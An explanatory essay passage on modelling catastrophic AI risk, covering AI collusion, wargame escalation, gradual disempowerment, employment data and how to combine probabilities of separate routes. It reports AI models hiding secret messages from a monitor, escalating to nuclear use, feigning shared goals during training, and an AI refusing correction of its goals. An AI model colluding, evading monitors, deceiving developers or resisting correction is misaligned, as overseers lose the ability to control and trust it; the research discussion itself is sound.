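The evidence on whether rivals' AI systems would collude is mixed. After petrol stations in Germany began using algorithms to set prices, profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned to collude. They also describe a test in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable monitor 26 percent of the time. Neither case is close to a conspiracy against humanity, but both suggest that we can't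 assume AI systems will act independently just because their owners are rivals. If many of the systems are copies of the same model, they may also share its faults, leaving fewer independent checks than there seem to be.

Dung's story is also about takeover, and the rivalry it describes does less to prevent the two dangers in this section. Ten automated companies could stop each other from ruling the world while together using up its farmland. To avoid that, or a war, they would have to cooperate, but Dung's story depends on their not cooperating. Agreements that people can see and enforce could resolve this, as long as the AI systems made no secret ones. That is possible, but it requires more than having many rivals.

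Payne's games suggest that time pressure can turn rivalry violent. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. In the games about a rising power and a declining one, models regularly reasoned that they should act before the balance of power shifted. A government that expects AI to give its rival a permanent lead would be in much the same position, and it couldn't extend the deadline.

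Payne also concludes that rivals who believed each other's threats escalated faster, which would be a problem for deterrence, but his evidence is thin. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But GPT-5.2 also found its copy highly credible, and that game lasted the full 40 turns. What each side expects the other to do seems to matter more than how credible it finds the other. Other models expected GPT-5.2 to show restraint, and in games without a deadline they exploited this and beat it every time.

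The same applies to deterrence between states competing to build the strongest AI. Each could threaten to sabotage its rival's data centres if the rival got too far ahead. This might restrain both if they could see each other's progress and had time to negotiate. But if one side believed its rival was weeks from an unbeatable lead, it would have a reason to carry out its threat at once, and the rival would have a reason to hide its progress.

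AI might help to prevent such conflict. Hammond and colleagues name uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make believable promises as two widely recognised causes of war, and they suggest that AI could monitor agreements, mediate disputes and enable new kinds of binding commitment. But those commitments can include threats, and a machine could be bound to carry out a threat even if it was based on a mistake. Critch and Russell imagine many governments adopting mediation software because it settles disputes quickly. The software learns to keep its users satisfied by settling each immediate quarrel, while the treaties become too complicated for anyone to manage without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

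## How could gradual economic disempowerment lead to catastrophe?

In Critch and Russell's production web, companies stop looking after people they no longer need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to governments and culture, and argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

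They start by observing that these large systems mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. The systems do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to miss because it has always been true. A government that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that nobody will work for has to close.

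The argument then goes in six steps:

1. AI takes over more and more human work, including the work of making decisions.
2. Companies and governments come to depend less on people.
3. People lose the leverage that this dependence gave them, and their votes and purchases count for less too.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people did.
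5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse.
6. People can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and they have no way to get their influence back.

Competition pushes companies to automate, as in the production web, so this outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. Automation may not look like replacement at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower individuals, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone.

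Kulveit and colleagues compare states that rely on AI to *rentier states*, whose governments live on income from a resource such as oil. Such a government has less need to tax its people, so it has less reason to bargain with them. Any government could be in that position if AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the administration and policing.

Culture changes in a similar way. Until recently, only people could create and spread stories, fashions and political ideas. AI can now produce them in huge quantities and learn which ones hold people's attention, whether or not they do people any good. One idea that could spread this way is that people should hand over more decisions to AI.

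The fifth step connects what would otherwise be three separate worries. Wealthy automated companies could lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws could make them wealthier. AI-made culture could persuade voters to accept both. Fixing one system can also shift the burden to another. For example, if people lose their wages and the government supports them instead, they become more dependent on the government when it needs them less.

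Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income today. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but people's share falls to 15 percent and automated companies reinvest the rest. People are 50 percent richer but direct only a small part of economic activity, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if the companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

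*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a shorter version of this route, in which AI drives people out of paid work and they can no longer afford basic necessities. That version is incomplete because a government could give them money. The full argument has to use the links through politics and culture to explain why it wouldn't.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

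In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) uses a broader term, *accumulative* risk, for cases where many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls a risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

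Her example is set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, connected household devices have given hackers new ways in, governments watch everyone, and nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. Society still functions, though badly, until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash. People who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened or what to do, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

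In a list of separate routes, each route could cause a catastrophe by itself. Kasirzadeh's scenario is more like Barak's hot mess, because the damage from one problem depends on how far the others have already gone. For example, a blackout would destroy a society only if other problems had already weakened it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say there are five such disruptions, each with an independent 50 percent chance of becoming severe.

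| What it takes for society to become fragile | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five disruptions become severe | 3% |
| At least four of the five do | 19% |
| Any one of them does | 97% |

The top row is a chain and the bottom row is a list of separate routes. Accumulation is more like the middle row, because society can absorb only some damage. But that row is still too simple, because Kasirzadeh expects the disruptions to amplify each other, which would raise the chance of a fourth above 50 percent once three had happened. It also leaves out the trigger that a fragile society needs before it collapses.

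Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

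Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one from Kulveit and colleagues end differently, though writers often group them together. Hers ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires no trigger or collapse, and the economy could be booming when people lose their last real influence over it.

### What the employment figures show

Labour economists can test the first step, the replacement of human work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of their work a language model could do, then compares employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

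They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, not from job losses.

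The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, perhaps because they know things that nobody has written down.

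Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, challenged the finding as soon as the first version appeared. One rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and companies cut hiring. That probably explains some of the gap, but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

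A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that finds no widespread decline in AI-exposed jobs. Both findings can be right, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their employment barely changes the total. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field as still at an early stage.

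Even if AI caused the entire gap, this would be only early and partial evidence for the first of the six steps. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI making most human work unnecessary, at every age and skill level. The payroll figures show employers hiring fewer beginners in some occupations while total employment grows, with little effect on base pay.

The number of jobs is also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. A company could keep all its staff but depend on them much less, or cut half of them and be unable to operate if the rest went on strike. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI, but someone who uses it to draft emails still does work the employer needs. The share of national income that goes to wages would be more informative, especially if it fell a long way and stayed low.

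### The links that payroll data can't reach

Political economists can study rentier states to test whether governments become less responsive when they stop needing their citizens' money, but these states don't all behave alike. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, presumably in part because it was one before it found the oil. If so, countries with strong institutions might keep them even if AI makes their governments less dependent on their citizens' money.

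However, Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, and most of them pay tax on their wages. No government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Political scientists know a good deal about what makes rulers give way. Elections matter, but so do strikes and the chance that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Strikes don't work against an employer who doesn't need workers, and an automated police force wouldn't refuse to fire. Researchers can measure how much these threats have mattered in the past, but they can't observe what happens to elections when every other threat has gone.

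In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, they include plenty of feedback that worsens the decline but none that would slow it. People who feel threatened by AI might organise, demand new laws or refuse to use it, and countries might adopt it at very different speeds.

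Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology as something that opens a door, while people decide whether to walk through it. Their choice depends on what they believe will happen, and beliefs can have large effects even when they are wrong. For example, a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

Jedlička's criticism is largely fair, though he overstates it in Kasirzadeh's case. She allows for temporary recoveries and describes a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Jedlička also doesn't show that opposition would usually succeed. He uses his historical examples mainly to notice patterns, and says they don't imply that AI will repeat any of them.

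Opposition could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. A forecaster who thinks mass resistance would prevent gradual disempowerment should therefore allow for the chance that some of that resistance turns into violence or war.

### Would ownership or votes be enough?

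If everyone owned shares in the automated economy, people who lost their jobs could still live on the profits and tell the companies what to do. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argues that owning capital won't prevent disempowerment. It is hard to own a share of everything while new industries are replacing old ones, and many people have no savings to invest.

Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Today, a worker who loses her savings can still earn more. People who live entirely on investments could lose their whole income if the government stopped protecting their property, and without jobs they would be less able to put pressure on the government.

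An owner may also have little real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. Shareholders who couldn't understand what their companies were doing might end up in a similar position. The monarchy is a weaker example of losing power quietly, though, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and another revolution removed James II. If the human owners of an AI economy lost power that way, it would look more like the takeover in Carlsmith's chain.

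*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is more optimistic about politics. It argues that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax AI-run businesses and give the money to people who lost their jobs. Such taxes might even do less economic harm than taxes on people, because an AI system may have no interest in leisure and so wouldn't work less if its income were taxed more.

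This objection is strong for the near future, because governments can pass such laws now, while they still need workers and taxpayers. It is weaker against the later steps, in which officials might stop obeying voters they no longer need, and voters might stop forming their own opinions in a culture that AI has largely produced. The objection depends on votes continuing to influence governments, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

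### Could AI represent people, and could people change their minds?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI that shared our aims might run things better, so refusing to hand over control could be a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since one of their proposals is to develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.

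*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that people disagree about how the problem relates to alignment. Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". An AI that faithfully obeys a tax office serves the office, which isn't necessarily the same as serving taxpayers. If the officials' AI faithfully obeyed one president instead, the danger would be dictatorship.

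AI delegates would protect people's influence only if people could dismiss them. Someone who can replace her delegate still has power, even if she always takes its advice. If she can't replace it, she depends on its goodwill. She might still do very well, and whether the outcome would be a catastrophe depends on how much one values people being in charge.

The same response raises the possibility that we could deal with the problems as they emerge. By the time a risk of AI takeover or a coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to act, but a loss of influence that takes decades should leave time to notice and change course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a guess that outcomes of this kind are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from an extreme concentration of power.

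People seem able to notice that they are losing influence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published indicators that follow employment almost in real time, and Kulveit and colleagues want similar measures of how much influence people retain in each system. But noticing the problem early may not be enough to fix it, because a country that put people back in charge of its factories and army might fall behind its rivals. Each government could recognise the danger and still wait for the others to act first.

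How long people can wait to take back control depends on what they give up. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the systems they rely on, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A city that hands its power grid to AI can take it back if it keeps training engineers, but if it stops, after 30 years nobody may know how. Irreversibility is therefore a separate step in this route, and people could start checking for it well before it mattered.

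### Why some definitions leave it out

A forecaster who was certain that gradual disempowerment would happen might still have to leave it out of an estimate of existential risk. Ord's definition of existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, seems broad enough to include it. But Kasirzadeh quotes a passage in which Ord says he means "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that add up to something bad. On that reading, a slow loss of influence doesn't count, even if it is complete. One could answer that there must be some moment when the last chance of recovery disappears, even if nobody recognises it at the time.

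Other definitions exclude it because of how the world would look afterwards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration between people who disagreed about AI risk, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in population or economic output. A rich, populous world in which people had no say wouldn't qualify. Cappelen and colleagues would also exclude some of these worlds if people kept enough freedom in their own lives. Even Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk requires a collapse, so it covers gradual disempowerment only if the economy eventually fails the people who depend on it.

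## How do separate routes add up to one total?

A forecaster who has a probability for each route still has to combine them. Suppose the forecaster has estimated the chance that each route leads to a catastrophe by 2100, meaning that at least a tenth of humanity dies or that people lose all real say in their future. The numbers are invented:

- takeover by misaligned AI: 5 percent;
- bioweapon misuse: 3 percent;
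- conflict between AI-equipped powers: 4 percent;
- gradual disempowerment: 2 percent.

The total is the probability that at least one of these catastrophes happens. It must lie between 5 percent (the largest single figure) and 14 percent (the sum of all four). Where it falls in that range depends on how often the catastrophes occur in the same future.

For two routes the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

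Adding the first two terms counts every future with both catastrophes twice, so we subtract their probability once. If there is a 1 percent chance of both a takeover and a bioweapon catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 5 + 3 − 1, or 7 percent. With four routes, we subtract the overlap of every pair. That subtracts too much where three catastrophes happen together, so we add back the overlap of every three and then subtract the chance of all four.

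Nobody has data on these overlaps, so the forecaster has to assume something about them.

| Assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| No two of the catastrophes ever happen together | 14% |
| The routes are independent | 13.3% |
| The other three happen only in futures that also have a takeover | 5% |

For the middle row, the chance of avoiding all four catastrophes is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.98, or 86.7 percent, so the chance of at least one is 13.3 percent. This is close to the simple sum of 14 percent because two rare events seldom coincide by chance. The difference is much larger for a pessimist. Risks of 50, 30, 40 and 20 percent add up to an impossible 140 percent, but if they are independent the total is 83 percent.

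### When the routes share a cause

Independence is hard to defend here, because all four routes might depend on powerful AI. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds it by 2100, and that none of the catastrophes can happen without it. To keep each route's overall risk the same, we have to double its risk in the futures where powerful AI exists, to 10, 6, 8 and 4 percent. If the routes are independent within those futures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 25.3 percent in those futures and half that, 12.6 percent, overall.

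The total is lower than 13.3 percent because the catastrophes now cluster in the same futures, and they cluster more when the shared cause is rarer. Each of the four routes has the same overall risk as before in every row of this table.

| Chance of powerful AI | Risk of each route if it arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5%, 3%, 4%, 2% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 10%, 6%, 8%, 4% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 25%, 15%, 20%, 10% | 10.8% |
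| 10% | 50%, 30%, 40%, 20% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 100%, 60%, 80%, 40% | 5% |

In the last row, powerful AI always leads to a takeover, so the other routes add nothing to the total.

A shared cause lowers the total only if each route's overall risk stays fixed. If we learn that the cause is more likely than we thought, the risk of every route rises. For example, if the forecaster became 90 percent sure of powerful AI and kept the second row's conditional risks the same, the total would rise from 12.6 to 22.8 percent.

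The example probably exaggerates how much the routes depend on this one cause. An AI system that answers questions well might be enough for some bioweapon attacks, and specialised tools might be enough for gradual disempowerment. But the routes also share other causes. A government that ignores warnings about one danger from AI is likely to ignore warnings about the rest, and very fast progress leaves less time to prepare for any of them.

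### How engineers combine failures

Engineers who analyse fault trees have the same problem, and they start by breaking the tree into *minimal cut sets*. A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the failure at the top of the tree, but aren't enough if any one of them is missing. Each cut set is therefore a chain, and the full list of cut sets gives the routes to the failure.

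*Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011) explains how a program sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines cut sets, which are sets of events that together cause a failure. One example has four independent events, A (20 percent), B (50 percent), C (70 percent) and D (20 percent). The failure occurs if A, B and C all happen (7 percent) or if A and D both happen (4 percent).

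| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the cut sets | 0.07 + 0.04 | 11% |
| Treat the cut sets as independent | 1 − (0.93 × 0.96) | 10.7% |
| Subtract the true overlap | 0.07 + 0.04 − 0.014 | 9.6% |

The overlap is 1.4 percent, five times what it would be if the cut sets were independent, because both include A. Once A has happened, both cut sets are partly complete. Powerful AI has the same effect on the four routes to catastrophe.

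The program uses the second method by default because a typical model can produce millions of cut sets, and the exact method is practical only for about 50. For AI, the exact formula for four routes has only 15 terms, so the arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know what values to give those terms.

Some shared causes don't appear in the tree. NASA calls the resulting failures *common-cause failures*, and gives the example of several valves that somebody installed backwards and nobody tested. An analyst who knew about the mistake could add it to the tree as a separate event. Otherwise, the analyst has to add an allowance for causes like it.

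Even a small allowance for shared causes can dominate the result. Suppose a system fails only if three identical parts all fail, and each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the parts fail independently, the system's chance of failing is 1 in a billion. But if 1 percent of each part's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. NASA recommends trying different values for the allowance to see how much the answer changes, which is also good advice for a forecaster who can't measure the overlap between routes.

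*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods suit machines better than they suit AI. Analysts who use fault trees assume they can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. That is reasonable for a reactor but not for general-purpose AI, which has many uses and can fail in ways that are hard to notice.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, also found that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent. They think this assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so two steps of a cyberattack become easier together. But modelling every such connection is a lot of work, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be related and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues suggest using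 several models with different assumptions and checking whether the results agree. Models that give different totals can still be useful if the same safety measure reduces the total most in all of them.

### Safeguards that fail together

Overlap between routes lowers the total risk, because one route is enough for a catastrophe. But a route leads to catastrophe only if all its safeguards fail, so anything that makes them fail together raises the total. The same applies to the survival stories in Cappelen and colleagues' model, which must also all fail.

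Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single safeguard.

To see which of these is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI:

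- people rate the AI's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common;
- another AI does the rating, following written principles;
- a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI, in the hope that the stronger one will learn what the weaker one intended.

Dung and Mai judge that all three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is that the AI learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Another is that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, so the supervisor can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. The others are very advanced or sudden progress in AI, narrow training that causes bad behaviour in many other areas, and good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations. A developer who used all three techniques would therefore have far less protection than three independent techniques would give.

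Other combinations look better. One pairs a debate between two AI systems, judged by a human, with a technique that finds and changes the patterns inside an AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty. For six of the seven conditions, Dung and Mai think at least one of these two techniques would still work. The seventh condition, good behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations, threatens every technique they examined except building an AI designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They expect such an AI to be much less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future.

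Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They assessed the techniques by reasoning from the literature, not by testing them. Two techniques with the same weakness also won't necessarily fail in the same case. Still, the analysis is a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar safeguards as if they were independent.

Whether safeguards fail together can greatly change the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that powerful AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving and that it would take over unless at least one of three safeguards worked. Each safeguard fails 20 percent of the time. The risk of takeover is 0.4 percent if they fail independently and 10 percent, or 25 times as high, if they always fail together. By comparison, even complete overlap between the four routes lowered the total by less than a factor of three. A forecaster with limited time would probably do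 better to study how safeguards fail together than how the routes overlap.

### The same disaster under two names

Carlsmith's estimate of takeover risk may already include some pandemics that a misaligned AI starts, so adding a separate estimate for bioweapons could count those pandemics twice.

NASA warns analysts against giving the same event two names in a fault tree. If both names appear under an OR gate, the analyst counts the event twice and overestimates the risk. Under an AND gate, the analyst treats one failure as two and underestimates the risk. NASA's solution is to give each event a single name and use it everywhere in the tree.

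The equivalent for AI is a rule that assigns each disaster to one route, for example by whose aims it serves. Suppose the forecaster's 3 percent for bioweapons included 1 percentage point for pandemics that a misaligned AI starts, and the 5 percent for takeover already included them. The rule counts those pandemics only under takeover, so the bioweapon figure falls to 2 percent and the sum of the four routes falls from 14 to 13 percent.

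Some cases are hard to assign even with a rule. For example, a misaligned AI might persuade an extremist to release a virus in an attack that serves both of them. It doesn't matter much which route the forecaster assigns such a case to, as long as they count it only once.

Double counting is a greater danger when a forecaster combines figures from different people. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a formula for the risk from AI takeover, and its definition of takeover includes people voluntarily giving AI control over decisions because it is more efficient. That definition covers much of gradual disempowerment, so a forecaster who used the formula and then added someone else's estimate for gradual disempowerment would count many of the same futures twice. The formula does leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so, as Growiec and Prettner point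 out, the total risk is greater than their analysis covers.

### When one catastrophe triggers another

Some catastrophes could also cause others. A war might push a government to deploy an AI system it hadn't tested properly, and that system might then seize power. If the war itself was a catastrophe, the takeover doesn't raise the total, because we have already counted that future.

The trigger does raise the total if it isn't a catastrophe itself. Suppose the forecaster estimates the risk of takeover at 4 percent, assuming peace, but there is a 10 percent chance of a limited war that would raise the risk to 14 percent. The overall risk of takeover is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14, or 5 percent. If the forecaster leaves out the war because it would kill too few people to count as a catastrophe, the estimate is a percentage point too low.

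Influence can also run both ways. Fear of a rival's AI could start a conflict, and the conflict could speed up the race to build stronger AI. An ordinary fault tree can't include such a loop, because the tree would show a failure causing itself. NASA tells analysts to cut the loop. The tree for system A then includes failures that begin inside system B, but not failures of B that A caused. This keeps the logic sound, but it leaves out how two rivals can keep provoking each other. According to Jackson and colleagues, Bayesian networks, which diagram events and their causes using conditional probabilities, can't include loops either unless the modeller extends them.

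### When one catastrophe prevents another

If AI takes over in 2040, it may leave no rival governments to fight a war in 2060. The forecaster therefore has to specify whether the 4 percent for conflict is the chance of a catastrophic war if no other catastrophe happens first, or the chance that a war is the first catastrophe to happen.

Suppose it is the former, and that the same is true of the other figures. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that the routes threaten humanity in a fixed order and that only the first catastrophe counts.

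| Route | Chance that no catastrophe has happened yet | Risk if none has | Chance of being the first catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Bioweapon misuse | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Conflict | 92.2% | 4% | 3.7% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 88.5% | 2% | 1.8% |

The last column adds up to 13.3 percent, the same total as for independent routes. A different order would change the individual entries but not the total. If the original figures were already the chances of each catastrophe happening first, the events would be mutually exclusive and the total would be 14 percent. The difference is small here but grows as the risks get larger.

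Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, build this kind of ordering into their formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They define "doom" as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The four probabilities are:

- *p₁*: AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within the chosen period;
- *p₂*: given that, AI takes over the most important decisions;
- *p₃*: given a takeover, the AI's goals are misaligned with human flourishing;
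- *p₄*: given a takeover by an AI with good goals, it won't let those goals be corrected when circumstances change.

In the second case, an aligned AI might make the economy grow so fast that pollution becomes deadly, then refuse to change course. The factor (1 − p₃) restricts this branch to futures where the AI was aligned at first. No future can be in both branches, so we can add their probabilities without subtracting an overlap.

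In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, all four probabilities are 50 percent. The first branch comes to 12.5 percent and the second to 6.25 percent, for a total of about 19 percent. If researchers found a way to ensure that AI always starts with good goals, p₃ would be zero and the first branch would disappear. But the total would fall only to 12.5 percent, because half of the futures that would have ended in the first kind of doom would end in the second instead.

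If the four routes are independent, eliminating the 5 percent risk of takeover would lower the total by about 4.6 points, from 13.3 to 8.7 percent. Smith and colleagues describe this calculation, which sets an event's probability to zero and measures how far the total falls, as a standard way to judge the event's importance.

Growiec and Prettner's formula has two branches, but both require a takeover. It therefore assigns no existential risk to a future in which very capable AI arrives and people stay in charge, although misuse and war could still happen. We could fix this by adding a third branch, p₁(1 − p₂)q, where q is the risk from all other routes in such a future. If q were 10 percent and the other probabilities stayed at 50 percent, this branch would add 2.5 percentage points and bring the total to about 21 percent.

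One danger can also reduce another before either becomes a catastrophe. A small bioterrorist attack might lead governments to regulate AI more strictly, and a war that destroyed chip factories might delay powerful AI by years. When such effects are strong, the catastrophes coincide less often than they would if the routes were independent, so the total is higher and closer to the simple sum.

### How the endpoint changes the total

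The same four routes can give a very different result if only extinction counts. Suppose half of all takeovers would end in extinction, but only 2 percent of bioweapon catastrophes, 2 percent of wars and 5 percent of cases of gradual disempowerment. These shares are invented too.

| Route | Risk of catastrophe | Share ending in extinction | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
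| Bioweapon misuse | 3% | 2% | 0.06% |
| Conflict | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Total, if independent | 13.3% | | 2.7% |

The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent in a model that includes only takeover and 13.3 percent in a model with all four routes, more than two and a half times as much. For extinction, the figures are 2.5 and 2.7 percent, so someone who cares only about extinction could ignore the other three routes and miss less than a tenth of the total.

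This result depends almost entirely on the gap between 50 percent and 2 percent. There are reasons to expect some gap. RAND's team found that extinction by war or disease would be very difficult because people are so numerous and spread out. An AI that had taken over could keep looking for survivors, or use up what they need to live, but it might also leave people alive. If 20 percent of bioweapon catastrophes and wars ended in extinction, the total would be about 4 percent, with more than a third coming from the added routes. If only 5 percent of takeovers ended in extinction, the total would be about 0.5 percent, with roughly half coming from the added routes.

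Suppose the forecaster lowers their estimate of takeover risk from 5 to 0.5 percent and changes nothing else. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 13.3 to 9.2 percent, but the risk of extinction falls from 2.7 to 0.5 percent. So someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely can consistently think that AI is fairly likely to cause a catastrophe but unlikely to cause extinction.

Catastrophes can also combine to make extinction more likely. Suppose a quarter of the wars also set off an engineered pandemic, and the two together have a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. Conflict's contribution to extinction risk then doubles, from 0.08 to 0.16 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe stays the same if these pandemics all follow wars we have already counted.

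Gradual disempowerment added almost nothing to the risk of extinction, but it matters much more if we count any permanent loss, including disempowerment. If 95 percent of takeovers, all cases of gradual disempowerment, and 5 percent of bioweapon catastrophes and wars cause permanent loss, the total risk is about 7 percent, compared with 4.75 percent for takeover alone. Gradual disempowerment accounts for nearly all of the difference.

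Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 preprint, give a formula for permanent outcomes that works however much the routes interact:

P(E) = p_cat(1 − Q) + P(E without the catastrophe)

E is any of the three permanent endpoints, p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if that catastrophe happens. The first part of the total is the probability that the catastrophe happens and leads to E, which is p_cat × (1 − Q). The second part is the probability of reaching E without the catastrophe, through routes such as gradual disempowerment. The two parts can't overlap, because a future either contains the catastrophe or doesn't.

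Even with the formula, we have to account for dependence when we estimate Q. We can't simply multiply the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because the same causes may affect all three. Nor can we assume that recovery is independent of prevention, since the institutions that failed to stop a catastrophe might be the ones people were relying on to rebuild afterwards.

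Q can also be misleading when we use it to judge a policy, because it can fall even when the policy makes a permanent catastrophe less likely. Say there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, made up of 8 points from which humanity would recover and 2 from which it wouldn't, so Q is 80 percent. A new safety measure prevents 5 of the recoverable points and half a point of the permanent risk. The permanent risk falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, but Q falls to 67 percent, which makes humanity seem less resilient.

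## Do long chains push estimates down, and long lists push them up?

Every total so far depends on people's judgments of probability. People judge the same event differently when a question divides it up differently, so splitting one question into six steps or eight routes may by itself change the answer. Critics of Carlsmith's chain say that splitting the question into steps made his estimate far too low. But psychologists have found other ways of asking a question that make estimates too high.

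### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives about 1.6 percent.

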